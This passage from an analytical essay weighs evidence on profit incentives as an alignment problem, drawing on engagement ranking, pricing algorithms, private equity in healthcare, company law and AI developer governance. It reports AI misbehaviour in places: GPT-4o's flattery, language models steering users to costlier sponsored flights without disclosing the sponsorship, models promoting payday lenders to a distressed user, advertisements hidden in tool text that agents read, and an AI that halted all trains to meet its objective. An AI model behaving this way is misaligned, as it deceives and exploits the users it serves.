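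OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage flattery, and the company reversed the update within days, so this was mainly a failure of operator alignment. But this account comes from OpenAI, and the flattery was strong enough to be noticed quickly. Milder flattery might have passed the same tests and kept people coming back, giving OpenAI a financial reason to leave it in place.

### Health costs as a measure of need

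Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, which scored patients by predicting the cost of their care. Sick people usually need more care, and insurers already record what they pay for it. Predicted cost was also directly tied to money, because the programmes aim to prevent expensive emergencies.

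But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The researchers compared the scores of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital with their medical records. At the score needed to be put forward for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

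The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to test a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

A hospital that bought this software to find its sickest patients was choosing the wrong people, so this too looks like a failure of operator alignment. The case is less clear than OpenAI's, because an insurer that wanted only to cut its bills could find some use for a cost prediction. Even that insurer would benefit more from knowing which costs extra care could prevent, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may cost little for years and then need an emergency operation.

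### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would help people interact more with friends and family. The company began ranking posts in its News Feed by how much "meaningful social interaction" they were likely to produce. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes the point system Facebook used to measure this. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other. Before multipliers, ten substantial comments earned a post as many points as 300 likes, even if the commenters were arguing.

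Zuckerberg said that the change was for users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. According to internal memos, another reason was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company made nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling its users' attention to advertisers.

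The new measure rewarded posts that made people angry. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

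But the change worked for the business. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

In spring 2020 Facebook removed the boost it gave to civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after early tests showed that removing it reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, he would not launch the extension if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure.

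Facebook's vice president of engineering, Lars Backstrom, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation, and that a team was working to limit the damage. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook accepted the fix for civic and health posts but resisted it elsewhere to protect engagement. It therefore resembled both versions of Mark, who builds the polarising recommendation system in Korinek and Balwit's example. The memo is good evidence that the company put engagement ahead of a known fix.

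The evidence for the size of the harm is weaker. BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had his own reasons to complain. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. Facebook also had a commercial reason to limit the damage. In a training video, one employee said people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

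### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outside researchers compared Twitter's ranking of tweets with what users said they wanted. In early 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The company's experiments had shown that this ranking kept people on the site longer, which gave the company more chances to show them advertisements.

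In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user about all of these tweets in random order.

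The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. Ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the other political side, and they made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side.

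Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore suit each reader and still be bad for public debate.

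The third feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, so a real platform might do better. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Users could also switch from the default ranked feed to the chronological one, but in a 2023 sample of users of X (formerly Twitter), 76% were on the ranked feed.

### Experiments that changed or removed the ranking

People who see angrier tweets don't necessarily become more polarised. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

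A related experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's staff had blamed for spreading misinformation. According to the science news site Scimex, this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. Users knew less about the news, and their polarisation again didn't change significantly.

These results count against the strongest claims about what engagement ranking does to readers, although effects too small to detect could still add up across millions of people. They are weaker evidence about how ranking affects the people who write the posts. The Polish party still has the same reason to attack its opponents when a few thousand volunteers get a different feed. The volunteers' chronological feeds also contain posts by people who have learned which posts the ranking promotes.

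An experiment on X suggests another reason for the null results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who had to switch from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

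Neither switch significantly changed polarisation or well-being. The experiment did find a shift in opinion, which people will judge differently depending on their politics. The researchers also couldn't tell whether X's ranking favoured conservative posts because they drew more engagement or because its owner wanted it to. Only in the first case would the shift be a side effect of optimising a business metric.

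### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a direct financial interest in what its users buy. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. The advertisements reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. By August, OpenAI had launched them in several other countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan.

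In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and will be labelled and shown separately from them. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI begins testing ads inside ChatGPT* reports that the company also said it would not optimise for time spent or revenue at the expense of users' experience.

The field data are mostly consistent with the promise to keep advertising separate from answers. Search Engine Land's *Study* describes how SE Ranking, a marketing software firm, analysed more than 50,000 commercial ChatGPT prompts. Advertisements appeared on about 26% of them, always below the answer, and the answer named the advertiser's brand in only 4.44% of cases. To show that advertising had no effect on answers, SE Ranking would also need to know how often ChatGPT named the same brands when they weren't advertising.

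These data are less consistent with another OpenAI promise, made in February, that advertisements would not be eligible to appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics during the test. SE Ranking found advertisements on 28.7% of its healthcare prompts and 28.8% of its prompts about news and politics. Some of these prompts may fall outside OpenAI's definition of a sensitive topic (one concerned a newspaper subscription), and OpenAI may have changed the rule after the test began.

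Experiments suggest what could happen if a company let advertising into its chatbot's answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as assistants on a flight-booking site, with a prompt that encouraged them to favour sponsored airlines but did not order it. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

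When a user had already chosen another airline, the models often brought up the sponsored flight. They made no detectable false statements about either flight, but on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. They recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed rich (64% of the time on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). This difference isn't clear evidence of concern for the poor, because a firm that wanted only commission would do the same if rich customers were more likely to buy.

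The flight results partly reflect obedience, since the operator had asked for the sponsored airlines. The loan results are harder to excuse. In the replication in *Just Ask for a Table*, two older OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and ten open models did so in 95.8% of theirs. The test counted any mention of a lender as promotion, but a check of 30 answers suggested this inflated the rate by less than two percentage points.

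Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect on people. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. In the table, detection is the share of the books a participant identified as sponsored that actually were, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero.

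| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose one | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement made little difference, but persuasion had a large effect even on people who had been warned. ChatGPT's advertisements, as OpenAI describes them, are closer to placement. Separating advertisements from answers therefore seems to protect users better than labelling the advertisements does.

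The experiment doesn't show that persuasion left people with worse books. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others. Once they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. The harm would probably be greater if sponsors paid to promote overpriced or low-quality products.

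The separation could also break down outside ChatGPT's own pages. *Ads for Agents* (2026) reports that some servers that supply tools to AI agents put advertisements in the text the model reads. An agent that books a hotel could then read an advertisement that its user never sees.

There is a reasonable case for advertising, since OpenAI uses the revenue to help fund free access. In an economic model, *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that a limit on chatbot advertising can leave consumers worse off, because a company that loses the revenue may redesign its plans and offer some users lower quality. If quality stayed fixed, less advertising would improve what users get.

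### Petrol and rent

Pricing algorithms come closer to optimising profit directly, because a higher margin on each sale increases profit unless it drives away too many customers. By mid-2017, German petrol stations could easily buy automatic pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied how the software affected margins, the difference between the pump price and the station's wholesale cost.

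The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Because stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers relied on adoption across each station's brand, which is less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

Adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In local markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have benefited stations without competitors.

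Margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted pricing algorithms, which would fit the algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other, as Calvano's algorithms did in simulation. But the researchers could not see inside the software, and station owners may have chosen the settings that kept prices up. A 28% higher margin raises the pump price by much less than 28%. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the driver pays about 2 cents more per litre. The study did not accuse any particular company, so no company had to respond to it.

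Landlords gave the American software company RealPage private information about their rents and vacancies, and its software used this to recommend a rent for each flat. The news organisation ProPublica drew attention to the practice in 2022. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, arguing that landlords who should have competed for tenants were sharing information through the company and keeping rents up.

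RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, that the software also recommended lower rents when demand was weak, and that a housing shortage was the real cause of high rents. White House economists estimated in December 2024 that the software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, though the estimate relied on assumptions about how landlords would otherwise have set rents.

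RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Under the proposed terms, it could train its software on competitors' private data only if the data were at least a year old, and could not use any such data when recommending rents. In a separate lawsuit by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million, also without admitting wrongdoing.

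Buyers of the petrol and rent software wanted more money, and nothing suggests that the software optimised for anything else. Where it weakened competition, the extra money came from drivers and tenants. These cases are therefore better evidence than GPT-4o's flattery that pursuing profit can conflict with other people's interests. Under the RealPage settlement, landlords could still use software to seek the most profitable rent, as long as it did not use their competitors' recent private data.

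## Evidence from firms and markets run by people

The landlords and petrol stations that bought pricing software already wanted higher profits. To study the effect of a stronger profit motive without software, researchers look for organisations whose new owner or manager cares more about profit than the last one did. Such changes don't happen at random. An investor may buy a nursing home that is already getting worse, and researchers could then wrongly blame the investor for a decline that would have happened anyway.

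### Nursing homes and private equity

A private equity firm buys companies largely with borrowed money and usually sells them within three to seven years. Its managers typically receive a fifth of the profit on the sale, so they have a stronger and more short-term incentive to raise profit than most owners. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms had bought. They compared these homes only with other for-profit homes, so their results are about stronger versus weaker profit motives.

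Comparing each home with itself before the sale controlled for any lasting differences between homes. But after a sale, homes admitted healthier patients on average, which hid some of the harm. A simple before-and-after comparison showed deaths rising by only about 2%.

The researchers got round this by using distance, because patients tend to choose a nursing home close to where they live. Of the patients who lived relatively near a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the rest. The two groups were very similar in age, sex and health, so where a patient lived worked a little like random assignment.

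With this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by about two percentage points, a relative increase of 11%. Gupta and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. That total applies the estimate to every patient in the sample who went to one of these homes, although the method measures only the effect on people who chose a home because it was near. A further analysis suggested that the average patient faced a similar risk but some patients did slightly better.

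Staffing is a likely cause. Nursing assistants, who help patients move about and keep clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the most medical part of the work, and deaths rose proportionally less among the sickest patients (8%) than among the others (14%). Meanwhile, the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

A nursing home that gives worse care loses little money, because the government provides about three quarters of the average home's revenue at a fixed daily rate, whatever the quality, and patients hardly respond to published ratings. In other industries, researchers have found that private equity improved product quality and workplace safety. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing at homes that faced more competition and cut it at homes that faced little. The profit motive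 therefore seems to do more harm when customers can't judge quality or go elsewhere.

### Hospitals under new owners

The evidence from hospitals is similar but less consistent. In *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals acquired by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals, using about 4.8 million stays covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They counted complications developed in hospital that good care can usually prevent, such as falls and certain infections.

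After the purchase, these complications rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals, or 4.6 more per 10,000 stays. Infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, rose by 37.7% even though the hospitals placed fewer lines. Medicare pays hospitals less if they have high rates of these complications, so the harm already reduced their profits, but apparently not by enough to prevent the increase.

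Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the hospitals were admitting healthier patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. A later study by an overlapping team found more deaths in emergency departments. Miller, in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, reports seven more per 10,000 visits, from a baseline of 52. The same hospitals had cut spending on emergency department salaries by 18%.

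Other takeovers did no visible harm. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and a modest fall in emergency visits after private equity firms bought primary care practices.

Takeovers of German hospitals seem to have saved lives. Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg (2026), in *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke*, followed 125 hospitals that changed hands. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.24 percentage points relative to other hospitals, from a typical rate of about 12.8%. The hospitals also became more likely to have a laboratory for unblocking arteries, which a struggling hospital might not be able to afford alone. German hospitals receive fixed prices, so the new owners couldn't charge more. The study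 shows that a buyer with money can help patients, but it covered changes of ownership of every kind, so it isn't evidence that seeking more profit helps them.

### Managers with business degrees

A company can also pursue profit harder without a change of owner, if its new chief executive cares more about profit. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) studied American and Danish firms where a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without, and compared them with firms that made no such change. Within five years, workers' pay was 6% lower in the American firms and 3% lower in the Danish ones than it would otherwise have been. Profits rose relative to the firms' assets, but output, investment and productivity did not increase.

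Before the appointment, pay and output at the firms had followed the same trends as at other firms. The effect was also similar when the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died, so it's unlikely that the firms chose a cost-cutter because they were in trouble.

When foreign demand for Danish exporters' goods rose for reasons outside the firms' control, managers without business degrees shared the gain with workers. A 10% increase in the value added per worker raised wages by 1.7%, or about €680 a year for somebody earning €40,000. Under managers with business degrees, wages didn't rise. When exports fell, the two kinds of manager behaved alike.

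Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to what business schools teach, including Friedman's view of a company's responsibilities. That explanation is uncertain, because people who already care a lot about profit may be more likely to go to business school. Either way, how hard a firm pursues profit depends partly on who runs it, as with the baker who won't sack her cousin.

People disagree about whether the lower wages are a harm. Shareholders gained what workers lost, and by the shareholders' standard the new managers were better aligned than the old ones. But the usual defence of higher profits, that they reflect better or cheaper products, is hard to apply here because the firms didn't become more productive.

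### Markets in the laboratory

Critics of markets often also claim that buying and selling weakens people's morals. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in Bonn for *Morals and Markets* (2013). Each participant could save a laboratory mouse or accept money to let it die. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters kept alive those that participants saved.

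In an experiment described in Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 45.9% of the people who decided alone let a mouse die for €10. Other participants traded in a market where a seller and a buyer could split €20 if they agreed to the mouse's death, and 72.2% of these sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. The figure was 76% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that these results could support the opposite conclusion. A supermarket shopper sees a price and decides alone, without bargaining, whether to pay more for fair-trade chocolate, much like the people who decided alone about the mouse. They also pointed out that about as many mice died in the two-person market (47.7%) as when people decided alone.

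Falk and Szech (2015), in *Institutions and morals*, replied that a trade needs two willing people. If traders had been as willing as people deciding alone, only about 21% of the mice should have died (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann thought this calculation was wrong, because a trader who would accept €2 can win over a partner who wants €15. But nearly every deal was for €10 each, so such uneven splits must have been rare. In the larger market, 70% of the mice at risk died.

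Breyer and Weimann's more damaging objection was that the market differed from the individual decision in several ways at once. For example, people in the market played ten rounds, while those deciding alone chose once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested whether the number of rounds mattered. Participants could either take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

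| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

With the number of rounds held constant, the market made no significant difference. It looks corrupting when the top left figure is compared with the bottom right one, as Falk and Szech in effect did. The scoring explains much of the rise over ten rounds, since anyone who accepted 10 francs or less even once counted as willing. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57% with or without a market. They conclude only that this experiment doesn't show that markets weaken morals, and leave open whether markets ever do.

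A single experimental design can mislead in other ways, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) ran 45 at once in *Competition and moral behavior*. Independent teams each designed an experiment that compared moral behaviour with and without competition, and the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). This is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time.

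The true effects also varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Taken alone, the half of the designs that other teams rated as better showed no clear effect. So competition may make people behave slightly worse, but too little to explain what happened in the nursing homes. The owners' pay and the way the government set prices are better explanations there.

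### Where competition and profit helped

Competition can also improve care. In 2006 the English health service began letting patients choose their hospital. It paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they couldn't compete on price and had to attract patients in some other way. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with those that had few. After the reform, death rates fell more where there were more rivals, and spending didn't rise.

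An earlier English reform, in the 1990s, had the opposite effect. It also let hospitals compete on price, and nobody published their death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals with more rivals cut their waiting times, which buyers could see, while more of their heart attack patients died. Competition can also fail to help patients when prices are fixed. Bayindir and colleagues cite later research that linked competition in England to worse hip and knee replacements, and found no benefit for German heart attack patients. English public hospitals have no shareholders, so these studies are better evidence about competition than about profit.

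Chinese farming is a clearer case of people doing good by working for their own gain. On collective farms, a family that worked harder shared the benefit with everyone else. From the late 1970s, families could farm their own plots, deliver a quota to the state and keep or sell the rest. Provinces switched at different times, so the economist Justin Yifu Lin could separate the effect of the switch from other changes. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), he credited the switch with about half the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984.

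Over four decades of market reform, nearly 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty, by the World Bank's count. The state also built roads and schools, so profit-seeking doesn't explain the whole gain. By contrast, *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* describes shoppers under Soviet planning queuing for basic goods that were generally worse than foreign ones, and a huge black market that supplied what the planners didn't. Any estimate of the harm from profit-seeking has to be weighed against gains of this size, which the nursing home studies weren't designed to measure.

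### Targets without shareholders

Falk and Szech cautioned in 2013 that command societies don't generally place a higher value on moral outcomes than market societies do. Soviet factories had no shareholders, but their managers earned bonuses for meeting plan targets. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan counted output in tons. Managers also hid how much their factories could produce, because a good year would raise the next year's target.

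Soviet whaling crews earned bonuses for beating their targets, and over several decades they killed about 180,000 more whales than the government reported to the international body that set the limits. The Soviet Union had little use for much of the meat. A profit-seeking company might also have hunted whales to near extinction, but it would have had a reason to stop when it couldn't sell them.

Democratic governments have had similar problems. In the early 2000s, English hospital managers could lose their jobs for missing waiting-time targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes ambulances queuing outside emergency departments because the four-hour limit for treating patients only started once they were inside. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost their sight over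 two years. But when Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime, they found that the targets had also shortened waits for planned treatment.

Chicago schools faced penalties for low test scores. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classes whose scores jumped for a single year and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or other staff cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating rose when more depended on the scores. Cheating is worse than the neglect of creative thinking that opponents of such incentives feared, because the affected scores no longer measure even arithmetic.

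So a profit objective isn't necessary for this kind of failure, but it may make the failure worse. Comparing for-profit and non-profit hospitals in America is one way to check, because both work under the same payment rules. Medicare paid more for a pneumonia patient if the hospital recorded a more serious type of infection. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Silverman and Skinner found that between 1989 and 1996 the share of pneumonia patients in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points in non-profit hospitals, 23 points in for-profit hospitals, and 37 points in hospitals that switched from non-profit to for-profit.

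But non-profit hospitals aren't always more restrained. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied a Californian scheme that paid hospitals more if they treated many poor patients. Hospitals' responses depended more on whether they could keep the money than on whether they had shareholders. Private non-profit hospitals pursued the most profitable of these patients as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did, and saved much of the money instead of spending it on care. Public hospitals hardly responded, because local governments cut their funding for these hospitals when the new payments arrived.

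## Company law and the profit pressure on AI developers

American judges seldom enforce a duty to maximise shareholders' returns, though some have written statements that support the idea. Many people believe that the law imposes this duty on every public company. If it did, a listed AI developer that withheld a lucrative model for the public's sake could be sued and ought to lose. The most important rules are those of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are registered.

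### Ford's dividends and craigslist's free advertisements

The most quoted sentence on this subject comes from a dispute at the Ford Motor Company. By the summer of 1916, the company had finished its best year and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, decided to pay no special dividends, build new plants and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. At 600,000 cars a year, the price cut meant giving up at least $48 million. Ford said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a minority of the shares, sued.

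In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that companies like Ford's exist "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It ordered the company to pay a large special dividend. But it let the company build its new plants, because "judges are not business experts", and left wages and prices to the directors. The company could afford both the dividend and the plants, since it would still have had nearly $30 million after paying for all the planned building at once.

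The legal scholar Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence a gratuitous remark. The judges could have ordered the dividend under an older rule that directors may not withhold profits arbitrarily. Ford's motives are also less clear than the story suggests. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed cash for its huge River Rouge factory, so Ford had business reasons to keep the money.

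A Delaware case from 2010 is stricter. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster ran the website craigslist, which let people post most advertisements for free. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The two men said they feared that eBay would gain control after their deaths and start charging more. They adopted a "poison pill", a device that penalises anyone who builds a large stake.

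The Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the poison pill. The judge admired the craigslist directors' wish to serve the public, but held that directors of a for-profit company can't use a poison pill to defend a policy that openly rejects maximising shareholders' wealth. He also found that they had really acted to punish eBay for competing with craigslist. He did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements.

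The same judgment describes the "business judgment rule", under which a court normally presumes that directors were well informed, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. The court then accepts a decision that had any rational business purpose. Directors may therefore raise wages or give to charity if they can plausibly connect this to long-run shareholder value. They lose the presumption if, for example, they stood to gain personally.

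A board is well within these limits if it delays an AI model because an accident could ruin the company, and this reason is nearly always available. It might exceed them if it announced that it would sacrifice shareholders for humanity, with no benefit to them even in the long run. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law review article, Weiss considers the fear of lawsuits from profit-minded shareholders largely overstated. Still, as Hart and Zingales suggest, the belief that the law demands maximum profit may influence directors who have never tested it.

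### When a company is for sale

Directors have much less freedom when they sell control of a company for cash. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Revlon* in 1986, they must then seek the best price they can reasonably get. Shareholders who sell all their shares won't receive any long-term benefit, so directors can't cite one to justify accepting a lower offer.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. In his view, even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties, because it was so much higher than what their advisers thought the company was worth.

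A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have duties beyond serving shareholders. In Delaware, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. If Twitter had been one, its directors could have weighed Musk's suitability as an owner against the price he offered. Only a few public benefit corporations are publicly traded, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems.

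The wider duty is hard to enforce. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that people harmed by a company cannot sue over how its directors balance profit against the public interest. Shareholders can sue, but courts defer to the directors. The corporate form therefore lets a board protect the public but does not force it to, and a board that nearly always favours profit faces little legal risk.

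### What a century of company law suggests for AI

Weitzel, in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, argues that company lawyers have been working on the alignment problem for a century under other names. Failures of operator alignment correspond to "agency costs", which arise when managers don't do what the owners want, and social alignment corresponds to "corporate purpose", the question of whether a company serves society. Weitzel also tested an idea from company theory by giving AI systems several tiers of governance, and reports better control and performance than with a single agent.

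But better control by the operator is only half of what he wanted to borrow. Some of Shen and colleagues' teams of AI agents served their clients better than single agents did but behaved less ethically. Company law has a similar imbalance, because it has audits, shareholder votes and duties of loyalty to keep managers faithful to owners, but lawyers still argue about what a company is for more than a hundred years after Ford's case.

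Some of these tools also assume that the agent is selfish. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) gives the example of an AI system that researchers asked to design a railway network with as few collisions as possible, and which stopped all the trains. A rule against conflicts of interest would not have caught this, because the system had nothing to gain.

The history of harmful products may be more useful to AI policy than the theory of corporate boards. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, reviews that history in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). Companies sold tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and opioids for profit, and investors have often recovered their money and more from companies that never compensated for the damage they caused. Strine therefore rejects the textbook idea that shareholders are paid only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims.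 He compares competition to a football match with a weak referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. A conscientious owner on Alexander's polluted lake faces similar pressure and needs a rule that also binds her neighbours.

### OpenAI's capped profit and its replacement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that relied on donations. When it needed more capital, it set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit's control and sold stakes in them to investors, who agreed to make at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could earn up to $1 billion. The limit would matter only if OpenAI became enormously successful, which was the case its founders had in mind.

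In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul this structure. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California to object that control would pass from the nonprofit to the business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit caps, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors.

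An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Day to day, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the commercial board. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

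### Anthropic's trust after the flotation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Under the original plan, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would at first choose one of five directors and later three. It can now choose four of seven.

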